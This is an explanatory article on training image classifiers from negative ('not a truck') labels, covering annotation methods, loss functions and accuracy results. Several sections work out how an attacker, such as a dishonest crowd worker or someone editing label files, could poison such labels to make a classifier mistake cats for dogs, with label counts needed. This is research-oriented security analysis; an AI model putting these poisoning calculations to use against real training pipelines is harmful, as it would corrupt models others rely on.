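# How misleading negative labels make image classifiers confidently wrong

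## What is a negative label, and who could tamper with one?

A negative label names a class that an image does not belong to. A photograph of a cat, for example, might carry the negative label "not a truck". Researchers also call these complementary labels, and since 2017 they have built methods that train image classifiers on such labels alone, because people and machines can produce them quickly and cheaply. The labels often come from strangers, who may be able to make the classifier give wrong answers with high confidence by supplying false labels or carefully chosen true ones.

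### Scores, training and confidence

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of K classes. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs, has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long sequences of arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in a picture's pixels and outputs K raw scores, one for each class. These scores are called logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative.

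A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If z_k is the logit of class k, then

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

If the network gives the cat photograph a logit of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes, softmax yields about 65% for cat, 9% for dog and 3% for each of the rest. The classifier predicts cat, and its confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to the class it predicts, is 65%. With a cat logit of 6, the confidence would be 97%. Only the gaps between logits matter, so adding 5 to all ten changes nothing, and lowering the other nine by some amount has the same effect as raising cat by that amount. Softmax uses only the logits, not the true class, so a network that gives the same photograph a logit of 6 for truck and 0 for everything else is wrong with 98% confidence.

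Training sets the network's weights by reducing a loss, a number that grows as the network's output departs from the label. For an ordinary label "cat", the usual loss is −log(p_cat), which is 0.43 when the network gives cat 65% and 3.0 when it gives cat 5%. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over many thousands of images. The labels are its only information about the correct answers, so if a cat photograph is labelled "dog", training moves the network towards answering "dog" just as it would for a correct label. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks on training data, also notes that deep networks do not inherently distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones.

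### Ruling a class out

An ordinary label such as "cat" is a positive label. A negative label names a class the image does not belong to. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Complementary Labels*, proposed training on negative labels instead, arguing that naming a wrong class is much easier than choosing the right one from a long list. Mai, Lin and Nguyen (2026), in *CAVA*, give the example of an annotator who may have to look hard to tell whether an object in fog is a ship or an airplane, but can often see at a glance that it is not a truck.

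A negative label carries less information than a positive one. If all ten classes are equally common, a positive label supplies log2(10), about 3.3 bits, while "not a truck" supplies log2(10/9), about 0.15 bits. Ishida and colleagues point out that a negative label is an extreme kind of partial label, which is a set of classes said to contain the true one. It is extreme because it rules out only one class, so "not a truck" means "one of the other nine". With only two classes, "not a cat" means "dog", so negative labels differ from positive ones only when there are at least three classes.

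A negative label is wrong when it names the image's true class, as when the cat photograph is labeled "not a cat". (This is unrelated to a "false negative", which is a missed detection.) A correct negative label can also do harm if it is a selected negative label, meaning that someone chose it from the correct ones in order to mislead. For example, "not a truck" and "not a dog" are both true of the cat photograph, but an attacker who wants the classifier to mistake cats for dogs would choose "not a truck" because it doesn't rule out "dog".

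The phrase "negative example" causes some confusion here, since neighbouring fields use it for different things:

- An image with a label that rules out one class, like the cat photograph with "not a truck". The image still belongs to one of the K classes.
- An image that belongs to none of the classes, such as a photograph of a teapot given to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Engineers add such images so that the network learns to be unsure about unfamiliar things.
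- A pair that does not match. In contrastive training the network receives pairs, say a photograph and a caption, and gradient descent moves its internal descriptions of matching pairs together and those of non-matching pairs apart. The cat photograph with the caption "a red truck" is a negative pair.

Labels that rule out a class are the main subject from here on.

### Where negative labels come from

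Ishida and colleagues suggested picking a class at random and asking a crowd worker, someone paid to do small tasks online, whether an image belongs to it. A "yes" gives a positive label and a "no" gives a negative one. With ten equally common classes and honest workers, nine in ten answers will be "no".

Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *CLImage*, collected such labels on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They showed workers an image and four classes drawn at random, and asked for any one that was incorrect. Three workers labelled each image, each with a fresh draw of four classes, and the pay was three cents per ten images. On CIFAR-10 the workers named the true class by mistake 3.93% of the time, and across four datasets the rate ran from 2.80% to 5.19%. These rates are less impressive than they look, because a worker clicking at random on a ten-class problem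 would make this mistake only 10% of the time. The workers also favoured "airplane" and "automobile" overall, and leaned towards animals for pictures of vehicles. So the uniform assumption, under which each class other than the true one is equally likely to be named, fails for real people even when nobody means any harm.

Google used a stricter procedure for Open Images, a public dataset of about 9 million photographs. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) describes how existing classifiers proposed candidate classes for each image and people then verified whether each class was present. A "no" became a negative label. Trained staff did some of the checking, and when untrained internet users did it, Google took the majority of seven answers. Unlike in the cat example, an Open Images photograph can show several things at once, so the absence of a truck does not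 imply that exactly one of the remaining classes is there.

Machines now produce negative labels too. In *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, a system that takes an image and a text and answers in text. They prompted it with "Which label does not belong to this image?" and four options. On CIFAR-10, the model wrongly gave the true class in only 0.23% of cases, far below the human error rate. The error rate depended on the wording of the prompt. Asking for the option's number instead of its name raised the rate to 0.64% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it on the 100-class version of the dataset.

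Some training methods generate negative labels without an annotator. The method in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) does this for training images whose positive labels seem unreliable, because a false class is easier to find than the true one. With ten classes, a class chosen at random will be a correct negative label nine times in ten. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026), an overview of training with imperfect labels, lists further uses of negative labels in semi-supervised learning (where most images have no label), few-shot learning and medical image analysis.

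Several photo products also collect user feedback through a button for "this is not X". Microsoft's *Google Photos*, an example page from a set of design guidelines, documents a case from July 2020 in which Google Photos had filed a picture without flowers under "Flowers", and the user could take it out with "Remove results". Apple's photo app has an equivalent for faces, worded "This is Not [This Person]" according to Apple's *Find People and Pets in Photos on your iPhone or iPad*. These clicks give exactly the kind of label the theory describes, but neither page says that they are used for training. When Google Photos began asking users why they were removing a picture, with "Wrong person" among the reasons, Android Police's *You can now tell Google Photos why a pic doesn't belong* (2019) could only suppose that the answers would improve the algorithm. Google Photos also asks whether two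 groups of faces are the same person, as Google's *Set up & manage your face groups* explains, but the answer "Different" gives a non-matching pair, not a label that rules out a class.

### Ways of tampering

Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, notes that the effect can last because poisoning changes the model's weights. The better-known adversarial example leaves the weights unchanged and fools an already trained classifier by altering the image it is given, often in ways too small for a person to notice.

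An attacker may want to make the classifier worse in general (an indiscriminate attack) or to make it assign particular images to a chosen wrong class, called the target class (a targeted attack). A backdoor is a variant in which the classifier gives the wrong answer only when an image carries a chosen mark. Attacks that use negative labels also differ in whether the labels are wrong or are correct but selected by the attacker, and in how the attacker gets them into the training set. In the table, the photograph shows a cat and the target class is dog.

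| How the label gets in | Wrong negative label | Selected negative label |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker adds labels | A crowd worker marks cats "not a cat" | A crowd worker marks cats "not a truck" or "not a ship", never "not a dog" |
| The attacker rewrites existing labels | Someone with access to the label file changes "not a truck" to "not a cat" | Someone changes every "not a dog" on a cat photograph to "not a truck" |
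| The attacker influences labels made by a machine | Someone alters the images or the prompt so that the machine answers "not a cat" | Someone removes "dog" from the options the machine may choose for cats |

The collection procedure limits how many wrong negative labels a dishonest crowd worker can give. Under the four-option protocol of Wang and colleagues, the true class is among the options for 40% of CIFAR-10 images, so the worker can give wrong negative labels to at most 40% of the images they see, which is still ten times the accidental rate. The procedure doesn't prevent the worker from avoiding a particular true label. For a cat image, even if "cat" and "dog" are both among the four options, the worker can always avoid "not a dog" by choosing one of the two remaining answers, which are both true and harmless.

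In the yes/no procedure, by contrast, the worker does not choose the class, so he can influence which labels are collected only by skipping questions. He can produce a wrong negative label only when the random class happens to be the true one, about one time in ten. But he can also plant a wrong positive label by answering "yes" when asked whether the cat is a dog, which is ordinary label flipping. Voting helps against all of this tampering when several people answer the same question. In Open Images, four of the seven users would have to collude. The three workers in *CLImage* mostly saw different options, so their answers do not form a vote on any one class, and the standard benchmark uses only the first of the three labels.

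An attacker could plausibly work through crowd labelling. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) studies this kind of attacker for positive labels. The attacker cannot alter the images and corrupts only the labels that annotators return, to plant a backdoor.

When a machine makes the labels, an attacker can influence them without writing any. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) examines attacks through unlabeled images, in a setting where the learner has to infer what they show. Getting images into a large collection can be cheap. *SAGE* cites work by Carlini and colleagues which found that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million web images, by buying expired internet domains. An attacker could also tamper with the list of options from which a label is chosen. Mai, Chiang and colleagues gave each group of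 similar images a fixed list of four classes to improve learning, which worked with a suitable training method. On datasets with many classes, however, some classes never appeared as negative labels. An attacker who controlled the list could therefore decide which classes the labels can ever rule out.

### The state of the evidence

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that poisons a classifier trained on negative labels. *Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* (2022) has the closest title, but it is about training classifiers to withstand adversarial examples when only negative labels are available. The trainers create the attacks themselves by altering images. The evidence that negative labels are open to abuse is therefore indirect, and there are three kinds.

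Arithmetic from the learning rules is the most certain of them, but it covers only idealised cases. Given a loss and a set of labels, we can calculate which way a training step moves the probabilities and which answer gives the lowest loss. A real network also generalises from one cat to another in ways that no short formula captures.

Experiments with accidental or random errors come closer to practice. In *CAVA*, Mai and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a standard loss for negative labels, a fraction of which wrongly named the true class. Accuracy was 68.5% with 2% wrong labels, 38.7% with 5% and 7.9% with 10%. The fall at 5% is more informative than the one at 10%, because with ten classes and a 10% error rate, the true class appears in the labels as often as any other, and no method could learn anything from them. Because the errors fell on images at random and the experiment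 measured overall accuracy, it does not establish whether an attacker could make the network mistake cats for dogs.

Poisoning experiments with positive labels involve a deliberate attacker who chooses a target and sometimes a trigger. They make it plausible that people who control labels can control predictions, but it is uncertain how much of this carries over to negative labels. Changing a cat photograph's label to "dog" trains the classifier to predict a particular wrong class, whereas wrongly labelling it "not a cat" trains the classifier to avoid the right answer without specifying which class to predict instead.

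## How does a classifier learn from being told what an image is not?

A network can learn what a cat looks like from tens of thousands of negative labels, if each one correctly names a wrong class chosen at random. A single label isn't enough, because "not a truck" still leaves nine possible classes for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The explanation is mostly arithmetic, and the experiments that support it involve no labeling errors or attackers.

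### The class that nobody rules out

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, and 5,000 of them show cats. Suppose each photograph has one correct negative label and the uniform assumption holds, so every wrong class is equally likely to appear. Then about 556 of the cat photographs are labeled "not a truck", about 556 are labeled "not a dog", and so on for the other seven wrong classes. None are labeled "not a cat". Someone who could tell that these 5,000 photographs belong together, without knowing what they show, could identify their class by counting the labels, because the true class is the only one that is never ruled out.

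Probabilities for a single image work the same way. The negative label can name class k only if the true class is a different one, and in that case it names k with probability 1/(K − 1). Hence

P(negative label = k) = (1 − P(true class = k)) / (K − 1)

and solving for the true class gives

P(true class = k) = 1 − (K − 1) × P(negative label = k)

A blurred photograph might show a cat with probability 70% and a dog with probability 30%. The label "not a cat" should then appear 3.3% of the time, "not a dog" 7.8%, and the negative label for each of the other eight classes 11.1%. Multiplying 3.3% by nine gives 30%, and subtracting that from 100% recovers the 70% probability of a cat.

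Each image has only one label, so nobody can measure these probabilities image by image. The network has to pool the labels of similar images. It gives similar outputs for similar images, so an adjustment that lowers the probability of "truck" for one cat image also lowers it for others. Over many adjustments, the probability of every class except "cat" falls for cat images. Softmax probabilities add up to one, so the probability of "cat" must rise.

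Negative labels reveal the true class only because it never appears among them, while each wrong class appears with frequency 1/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. This gap shrinks as the number of classes grows. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and 500 training images per class. If each image gets one negative label, chosen uniformly from the wrong classes, then each wrong class appears only about five times among the labels for one class's images, and on average 0.6 wrong classes never appear. In Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and also 500 images per class, about 16 never appear. Even someone who could group the images perfectly by class would then have about 17 candidate classes left for each group.

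### Recovering the ordinary loss

Training on positive labels reduces the average loss, which statisticians call the risk. One way to use negative labels is to estimate the same average from them. Ishida and colleagues did this in 2017, but only for loss functions with a certain symmetry, which the usual −log(p) lacks. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2018) removed the restriction.

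Their recipe starts by computing the loss K times for the same image, once for each class, as if that class were the label. Write ℓ_k for the loss that the label k would give. The estimate is the sum of all K losses minus K − 1 times the loss for the ruled-out class:

estimated loss = (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_K) − (K − 1) × ℓ_(ruled-out class)

The formula works because, averaged over the K − 1 negative labels the image could have received, it gives the same loss as a positive label would. Each wrong class is the ruled-out one with probability 1/(K − 1), so on average the formula subtracts its loss exactly once, leaving only the loss of the true class. Statisticians call such an estimator unbiased because its errors average to zero.

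However, the loss estimated from a single label can be far from the true value. In the softmax example, the cat photograph has logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for everything else. The loss is 0.43 for cat, 2.43 for dog and 3.43 for each of the other eight classes, which adds up to 30.3. The label "not a dog" gives an estimate of 30.3 − 9 × 2.43, or about 8.4. The label "not a truck", or "not" any of the other seven classes, gives about −0.6. These nine estimates average to the correct loss of 0.43, though none of them is close to it.

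A real photograph receives one negative label and keeps it throughout training. If that label is "not a truck", training can reduce the estimate by pushing the truck logit down. Lowering that logit from 0 to −10 without changing the others takes the estimate from −0.6 to about −81, while the probability of cat rises only from 65% to 67%. The estimate has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it this way. A network with enough weights to memorise each training image's label can do this for every image separately and learn very little about cats. This is a severe form of overfitting, in which a network fits its training data at the expense of accuracy on new images.

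Ishida and colleagues observed the effect on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The estimated risk of a simple linear model fell below zero after about 100 epochs (passes through the training data). Its accuracy on new images peaked at about the same time and then declined. A small neural network's estimated risk turned negative much sooner, and its accuracy then dropped significantly.

Chou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead*, traced the problem to giving each image a single fixed negative label. When they gave every image a new random negative label in each epoch, the estimated risk still fluctuated but no longer stayed below zero, so the formula itself is sound. With fixed labels, a ResNet (a common design of image network) trained with this estimator reached 10.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would give 10%.

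The 2018 paper also proposed two repairs, which both divide the estimated risk into K parts, one for each true class. With positive labels, each part would be a sum of ordinary losses and could not be negative, so a part below zero is a sign of overfitting. The non-negative correction counts any such part as zero, so pushing it lower no longer reduces the estimated risk. Gradient ascent is more aggressive. Whenever a part falls below a chosen threshold in a small batch of images, it reverses the training step to raise the parts that are too low. When Chou and colleagues tried both on the same ResNet, accuracy rose to 30.8% with the non-negative correction and 37.4% with gradient ascent, which is still poor for ten classes.

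### Predicting the negative label

*Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) uses a different method, called forward correction. It keeps the ordinary loss and has the network predict which negative label an image will receive. A transition matrix T converts the network's class probabilities into probabilities for each negative label. T is a K by K table in which the entry T_ij is the probability that an image of class i gets the negative label j. If annotators give half of all cats the label "not a truck", the cat row has 0.5 in the truck column. The diagonal entries are zero because a correct negative label never names the true class.

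During training, the network first produces its usual probabilities p_1 to p_K. An extra layer then multiplies them by the table:

q_j = p_1 T_1j + p_2 T_2j + … + p_K T_Kj

The result q_j is the probability, based on the network's current predictions, that the image's negative label is j. The loss is −log(q_j), where j is the negative label the image was given. After training, the user removes the extra layer and reads the class probabilities directly. Yu and colleagues proved that, given unlimited data, minimising this loss leads to the same classifier as training with positive labels would. The proof requires that the table be invertible, meaning that the multiplication loses no information, and that the network be flexible enough to represent the true probabilities.

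The table also has to be accurate. When it is unknown, the paper proposes collecting true labels for five or ten easy images per class. A separate network learns to predict negative labels directly, and its average output on the images known to be cats fills in the cat row. On CIFAR-10 with uniform negative labels, forward correction reached 73.4% accuracy with the correct table but only 43.0% with an estimated one. The same network trained on true labels reached 90.8%. In this experiment, a badly estimated table lowered accuracy by 30 points, more than the 17 points lost by replacing positive labels with negative ones.

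Labels that departed from the uniform assumption in a known way gave better results. When Yu and colleagues drew the negative labels for each class from only three of the other classes, accuracy was 85.3% with the correct table and 84.6% with the estimated one. This is probably because the rows of such a table differ more from one another, so each label gives a stronger hint about the image's true class.

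### Penalising the ruled-out class

The simplest training rule is the complementary loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the ruled-out class. Since 1 − p is the total probability of all the other classes, this is the ordinary log loss applied to the statement that the image belongs to one of the other nine classes. For the cat photograph above, the loss is 0.03 with "not a truck", 0.09 with "not a dog" and 1.06 with the wrong label "not a cat". The loss is never negative, and once the ruled-out class has almost no probability, lowering that probability further barely reduces the loss.

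Chou and colleagues arrive at this loss by counting mistakes. If all we have is "not a truck", we can be sure that the classifier is wrong only when it predicts "truck". They call this event the complementary 0–1 loss and show that, under the uniform assumption,

error rate = (K − 1) × (rate at which the classifier predicts the ruled-out class)

If a classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the label reveals the error only if it is "not a dog", which happens one time in nine. A classifier with an 18% error rate therefore predicts the ruled-out class 2% of the time.

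Developers can use this relation to estimate a classifier's error rate without any true labels, but the estimate is less precise. With 5,000 test images and a true error rate of 20%, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 points with true labels.

Training cannot minimise a count of mistakes directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged. Chou and colleagues therefore replace it with a smooth function that grows with the probability of the ruled-out class, and they call any such function a surrogate complementary loss. The complementary loss −log(1 − p) is one example and exp(p) is another. They also class forward correction as a surrogate loss, and under the uniform assumption the connection is closer than that. Every entry of T off the diagonal is then 1/(K − 1), so for the ruled-out class j

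q_j = (1 − p_j) / (K − 1)

−log(q_j) = −log(1 − p_j) + log(K − 1)

With ten classes, the extra term is always log 9, about 2.2, regardless of the network's output. Adding a constant to a loss does not change its gradient, so forward correction and the complementary loss train the network in the same way here.

Chou and colleagues found support for this when they measured how far the training step from a negative label departed from the step the true label would give. On CIFAR-10, forward correction and the complementary loss had the same average squared error to five digits, while the unbiased estimator's error was about 250 times as large. Its steps are right on average over all nine possible negative labels, but each image has only one label, so this averaging doesn't happen. The surrogate losses introduce a small bias but make the steps much steadier, and accuracy improved accordingly.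 The ResNet that had stayed at 10.9% reached between 47% and 51% with them.

Forward correction and the complementary loss are mathematically equivalent, and in the same table of accuracies they scored identically with linear models on all three datasets of small greyscale images. With neural networks, their scores differed by 3.5 points for the ResNet on CIFAR-10 and by 12 points for a small network on handwritten Japanese characters. These differences presumably come from the training runs, for instance from random starting weights or the choice among five learning rates. Gaps of this size between other methods may therefore be weak evidence that one method is better.

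As Mai and colleagues point out, all of these losses fall as probability moves away from the class the label names, which is why a wrong negative label does harm. Even a correct negative label does not favour any of the classes it leaves open. If the network calls the cat a dog with 98% confidence, the complementary loss for "not a truck" is only about 0.002. The network has to learn the correction from other cat photographs labelled "not a dog".

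### What several labels per image add

By the measure used earlier, one positive label on a ten-class problem carries about as much information as 22 negative labels on separate images. With 100 classes, it carries as much as about 460. Ishida and colleagues found that accuracy on MNIST fell as the number of digits to tell apart increased. With 500 images per class, some set aside for validation, accuracy was about 95% for three digits and 56% to 59% for all ten. Part of that decline would occur with any kind of label, because ten digits are harder to distinguish than three. The amount of data also matters. A linear model that Chou and colleagues trained with the surrogate losses reached 90% on MNIST.

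Each additional negative label for an image supplies more information than the one before. On a ten-class problem, the first label reduces the candidates from ten to nine and supplies 0.15 bits. Five labels leave five candidates and supply one bit in total. The ninth label supplies a whole bit by itself because it rules out one of the last two candidates, and all nine together are equivalent to a positive label.

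According to *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (2019), early methods could use only one negative label per image. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* treats learning from single and multiple negative labels as separate branches of the field, with the second allowing anything from one to K − 1 negative labels per image for K classes. The complementary loss is easy to extend to multiple negative labels by applying it to each ruled-out class and adding the results.

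Experiments with multiple negative labels often use a great many per image. A common method picks the set of labels at random from all possible sets, so each wrong class is about as likely to be included as not. This gives an average of 4.5 labels per image with ten classes and about 50 with 100 classes. Collecting 50 negative labels per photograph by hand would take more work than naming the right class, so nobody would do it. These results show what the training rules can do with more information, but they are weak evidence of what cheap labelling can achieve.

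### Accuracy on clean labels

Reported results are hard to compare because the set-ups vary so much. With one uniform negative label per CIFAR-10 image, the complementary loss or its equivalent, forward correction, scored 47% and 51% in the ResNet experiments of Chou and colleagues and 73% in those of Yu and colleagues. In the table below, the complementary loss scores 80%. The rule is mathematically the same each time, but differences in networks, training schedules and other details change its score by more than 30 points.

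Studies also make different assumptions about how the negative labels arise, and Ye, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *libcll*, blame inconsistent results on this difference. Their software toolkit runs the main methods through one interface, on synthetic and real-world datasets, so researchers can compare them under the same conditions.

Methods that extract extra labels from the images score well above the plain complementary loss. One such method is PLNL, introduced in *Complementary Label Learning with Positive Label Guessing and Negative Label Enhancement* (Li, Li and Jia, 2025). It first trains the network on the complementary loss for 20 epochs. After that, it makes two altered copies of each image, one with mild changes such as flipping and cropping and one with stronger distortions, and records the network's predictions for both over the last few epochs.

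A copy passes the test if its predicted class has stayed the same over those epochs, has never been one that the image's labels rule out, and has always had a confidence above a threshold. The threshold is different for each image. It starts at 1/K and follows a running average of the network's past confidence on that image. What happens next depends on how many copies pass:

- If both pass, PLNL takes the predicted class as the true one and adds all the other classes as negative labels.
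- If one or neither passes, PLNL looks up the image's nearest neighbours, meaning the training images for which the network's outputs are most similar. It counts the negative labels on those neighbours and adds the most frequent one or two to the image's own. It adds labels more cautiously if neither copy passed.

The neighbour step applies the earlier counting argument to a few hundred images at a time. If 500 neighbours are all cats, each wrong class appears about 56 times in their negative labels and "cat" never appears, so the most frequent negative label is almost certainly correct.

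The table compares Li and colleagues' runs of PLNL and the plain complementary loss. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes, and STL-10 contains ten classes of everyday objects and animals, with only 500 labelled training images per class. All negative labels are correct and drawn at random.

| Dataset | Classes | Negative labels per image | Complementary loss | PLNL |
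|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1 | 79.9% | 94.8% |
| SVHN | 10 | 1 | 89.3% | 97.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 1 | 88.0% | 93.4% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 1 | 30.7% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | about 4.5 | 92.7% | 96.8% |
| STL-10 | 10 | about 4.5 | 61.6% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | about 50 | 49.4% | 64.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | about 100 | 9.0% | 11.9% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the gain over the plain loss can be achieved without PLNL's way of adding labels. POCR, a 2021 method that combines the complementary loss with a penalty when altered copies of an image get different predictions, scored 94.2% in the same comparison. PLNL's advantage is clearest on STL-10, where images are scarce and POCR reached 35.0%.

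By the end of training on CIFAR-10 with one label per image, PLNL had assigned a presumed true class to 93.4% of the training images, and 96.8% of these assignments were right. The other 3.2% were wrong, which is roughly 1,500 images. The method had added eight or nine negative labels to each of these images, and one of those labels ruled out the true class. So even if every label from the annotators is correct, the network still trains on wrong negative labels that come from its own mistakes.

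Learning from negative labels remains difficult when there are many classes, as the Tiny ImageNet row shows. In May 2026, Mai and colleagues blamed the uniform assumption, which spreads the labels too thinly over the classes. They restricted the negative labels to a subset of the classes, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of Tiny ImageNet more than sevenfold over traditional methods. Years earlier, Yu and colleagues found that training on CIFAR-100 with uniform labels did not converge. When the labels for each class were drawn from only five others and the network had the correct table, it reached 62.8% accuracy, compared with 69.6% for true labels.

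## How many wrong negative labels does it take to change the answer?

With ten classes, changing about 56 of the negative labels on 1,000 cat photographs could be enough to make a classifier answer "dog", whereas it would take 501 changes with positive labels. These numbers are calculated from the uniform assumption and an idealised learner that pools all the labels on images of one class. Nobody appears to have published them or tried the attack. Researchers have measured the effect of accidental errors, however, and in those experiments real networks lose accuracy at error rates well below the calculated threshold.

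### Random errors

Take 1,000 photographs of cats with one negative label each. If every label is correct and the uniform assumption holds, about 111 photographs carry "not a dog", about 111 carry "not a truck", and so on for the nine wrong classes. None carry "not a cat". A learner that averages over the class turns these counts into probabilities with the same formula that recovers the true class from negative labels:

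estimated P(true class = k) = 1 − 9 × (share of the labels that rule out k)

The result is 100% for cat and 0% for everything else.

Now let a fraction η of the labels be wrong, with the errors falling on photographs at random and the remaining labels still uniform. "Not a cat" then has a share of η, and each of the other nine labels has a share of (1 − η)/9. Cat stays the least ruled-out class as long as

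η < (1 − η)/9, which means η < 1/10

For K classes the limit is 1/K. Below it, the learner gives cat a probability of 1 − 9η and each other class a probability of η. With 50 wrong labels, that is 55% for cat and 5% for each of the rest, so the answer is still right. With 100 wrong labels, all ten classes have a probability of 10%. With more than 100, cat becomes the least likely class and the other nine are equally likely.

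Mai and colleagues reached the same limit in *CAVA* by working out which images carry a given label. If the classes are equally common, the proportion of cats among the images labelled "not a cat" equals the error rate. At 10%, those images are a random sample of the whole dataset, so the label contains no information. Cats are rarer among them than in the whole dataset when the error rate is below 10%, and more common when it is above.

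So an error rate above 10% reverses the information in the labels without destroying it. With 250 wrong labels, "not a cat" appears on 250 of the cat photographs and each other label on about 83, so anyone who knew the error rate could find the correct class by picking the most frequent label. The usual training rules assume that the labels are correct, so they move the network away from the correct answer.

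### Rewriting chosen labels

An attacker who can edit the label file needs fewer wrong labels than random errors would take to change the answer. Suppose the attacker wants the learner to classify cats as dogs. Correctly labelled photographs of dogs are never labelled "not a dog", and one in nine is labelled "not a cat". For cats, these two rates are swapped, and the counts of the other eight labels are the same as for dogs. If the attacker changes all 111 "not a dog" labels on the cats to "not a cat", the cats have the same label counts as dogs would, and the learner gives "dog" a probability of 100%.

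The answer changes well before that. After 56 changes, 56 of the cats carry "not a cat" and about 55 carry "not a dog", so dog is now the class ruled out least often. The learner gives it 50.4%, against 49.6% for cat. Each further change moves 0.9 percentage points from cat to dog, and 100 changes bring dog to 90%. The exact number needed depends on chance, because the count of "not a dog" labels varies by about ten either way between random draws. The attacker has to change just over half of those labels, typically between 50 and 61.

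With positive labels, all 1,000 cats are initially labeled "cat". The attacker has to change 501 labels to "dog" to change the answer to dog, 900 to bring dog to 90%, and all 1,000 to make the cats' labels match the dogs'. Each step takes nine times as many changes as it does with negative labels. The attack takes fewer changes with negative labels because they are less informative than positive ones, as Ishida and colleagues noted. A positive label always distinguishes a cat from a dog, but only one in nine of the cats' negative labels does.

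The difference between negative and positive labels grows with the number of classes, K, because the attacker has to change just over 1/(2(K − 1)) of a class's negative labels. In CIFAR-100, only about five of a class's 500 images would have a negative label ruling out any particular wrong class. Three changes would therefore be enough to change the answer, compared with 251 for positive labels. In practice, though, a network trained on uniform negative labels for 100 classes is so inaccurate that an attacker would gain little.

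The two versions of the attack differ in which learners they defeat. After 56 changes, the labels on cats still differ from the labels on dogs, since "not a cat" appears on 56 cats and would appear on 111 dogs. A learner using forward correction could still tell the animals apart if its transition matrix matched the tampered labels. After all 111 changes, the cat and dog rows of that matrix are identical, so no learner can separate cats from dogs using those labels, whatever it assumes about them.

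### Supplying a share of the labels

A dishonest crowd worker usually can't see or change what other people have written. Suppose the attacker labels a random share s of the cat photographs, may write anything on them, and never writes "not a dog". The honest workers label the rest and write "not a dog" on one in nine, so

estimated P(dog) = 1 − 9 × (1 − s)/9 = s

The attacker can't raise the estimate for dog above s, because none of their labels can cancel an honest "not a dog", but they can lower the estimates for the other classes. Cat falls below dog once more than (1 − s)/9 of all the labels are "not a cat", and the attacker can supply that many when s exceeds 1/10.

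With 110 labels, for instance, the attacker could write "not a cat" 102 times and use one label on each of the eight classes other than cat and dog. Dog would then have 11%, cat 8% and every other class 10%. The answer is wrong, but a one-point lead is far too small to be reliable with 1,000 photographs, because chance variation of about ten labels per class could easily put ship or frog on top instead. An attacker who needs the answer to be "dog" would want a larger share of the labels, or to see the honest labels first.

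The table compares the three kinds of tampering. It assumes ten classes and 1,000 cat images and, for positive labels, that random errors are spread equally across the wrong classes.

| Tampering | Wrong negative labels needed to change the answer | Estimate for dog at that point | Negative labels needed for dog at 90% | Positive labels needed to change the answer | Positive labels needed for dog at 90% |
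|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | just over 100 | 10% | impossible | just over 900 | impossible |
| Rewriting chosen labels | 56 | 50% | 100 | 501 | 900 |
| Supplying a random share | just over 100 | 10% | 900 | 501 | 900 |

In the last row, the negative-label counts include everything the attacker writes, including a few correct labels. An attacker who can only add labels needs a much smaller share of them to make a negative-label classifier wrong than to make a positive-label classifier wrong, but exactly the same share to make either classifier 90% sure of the target class. Only an attacker who can rewrite other people's labels can produce high confidence with a small share, unless training pushes the network's confidence above what the labels support.

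The way labels are collected can make the answer harder to change. The four-option procedure in *CLImage* offers the true class for only 40% of the images, so dishonest workers need to label about 22% of the cats, instead of 10%, before dog overtakes cat. The estimate for dog at that point is 22%.

### What real networks do with the labels

A network can't average over the cats directly. It can only pool labels across images that it treats as similar. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Label Sharing Efficiency in Complementary-Label Learning with Label Augmentation*, measured how well this works. They trained networks with the complementary loss on correct, uniform negative labels. During training, they tracked the probability that the network gave to the class each image's label ruled out, and the average probability it gave to the other wrong classes, which that image's own label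 did not rule out.

The probability of the ruled-out class fell to zero on every dataset, so the networks memorised each image's label. The probability of the other wrong classes fell too, which could happen only if the networks were applying labels from one image to another. On MNIST, the probability of each of these classes fell from about 11% to 0.7%. Applying labels across images worked less well on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues took each image's 128 nearest neighbours, judged by the network's internal representation of the images, and found that 4.5% of the neighbours' labels ruled out the image's own true class. Those labels were all correct for the neighbours themselves. A neighbour from another class has a one in nine chance of having a label that rules out the image's true class, so about 41% of the neighbours must have come from a different class.

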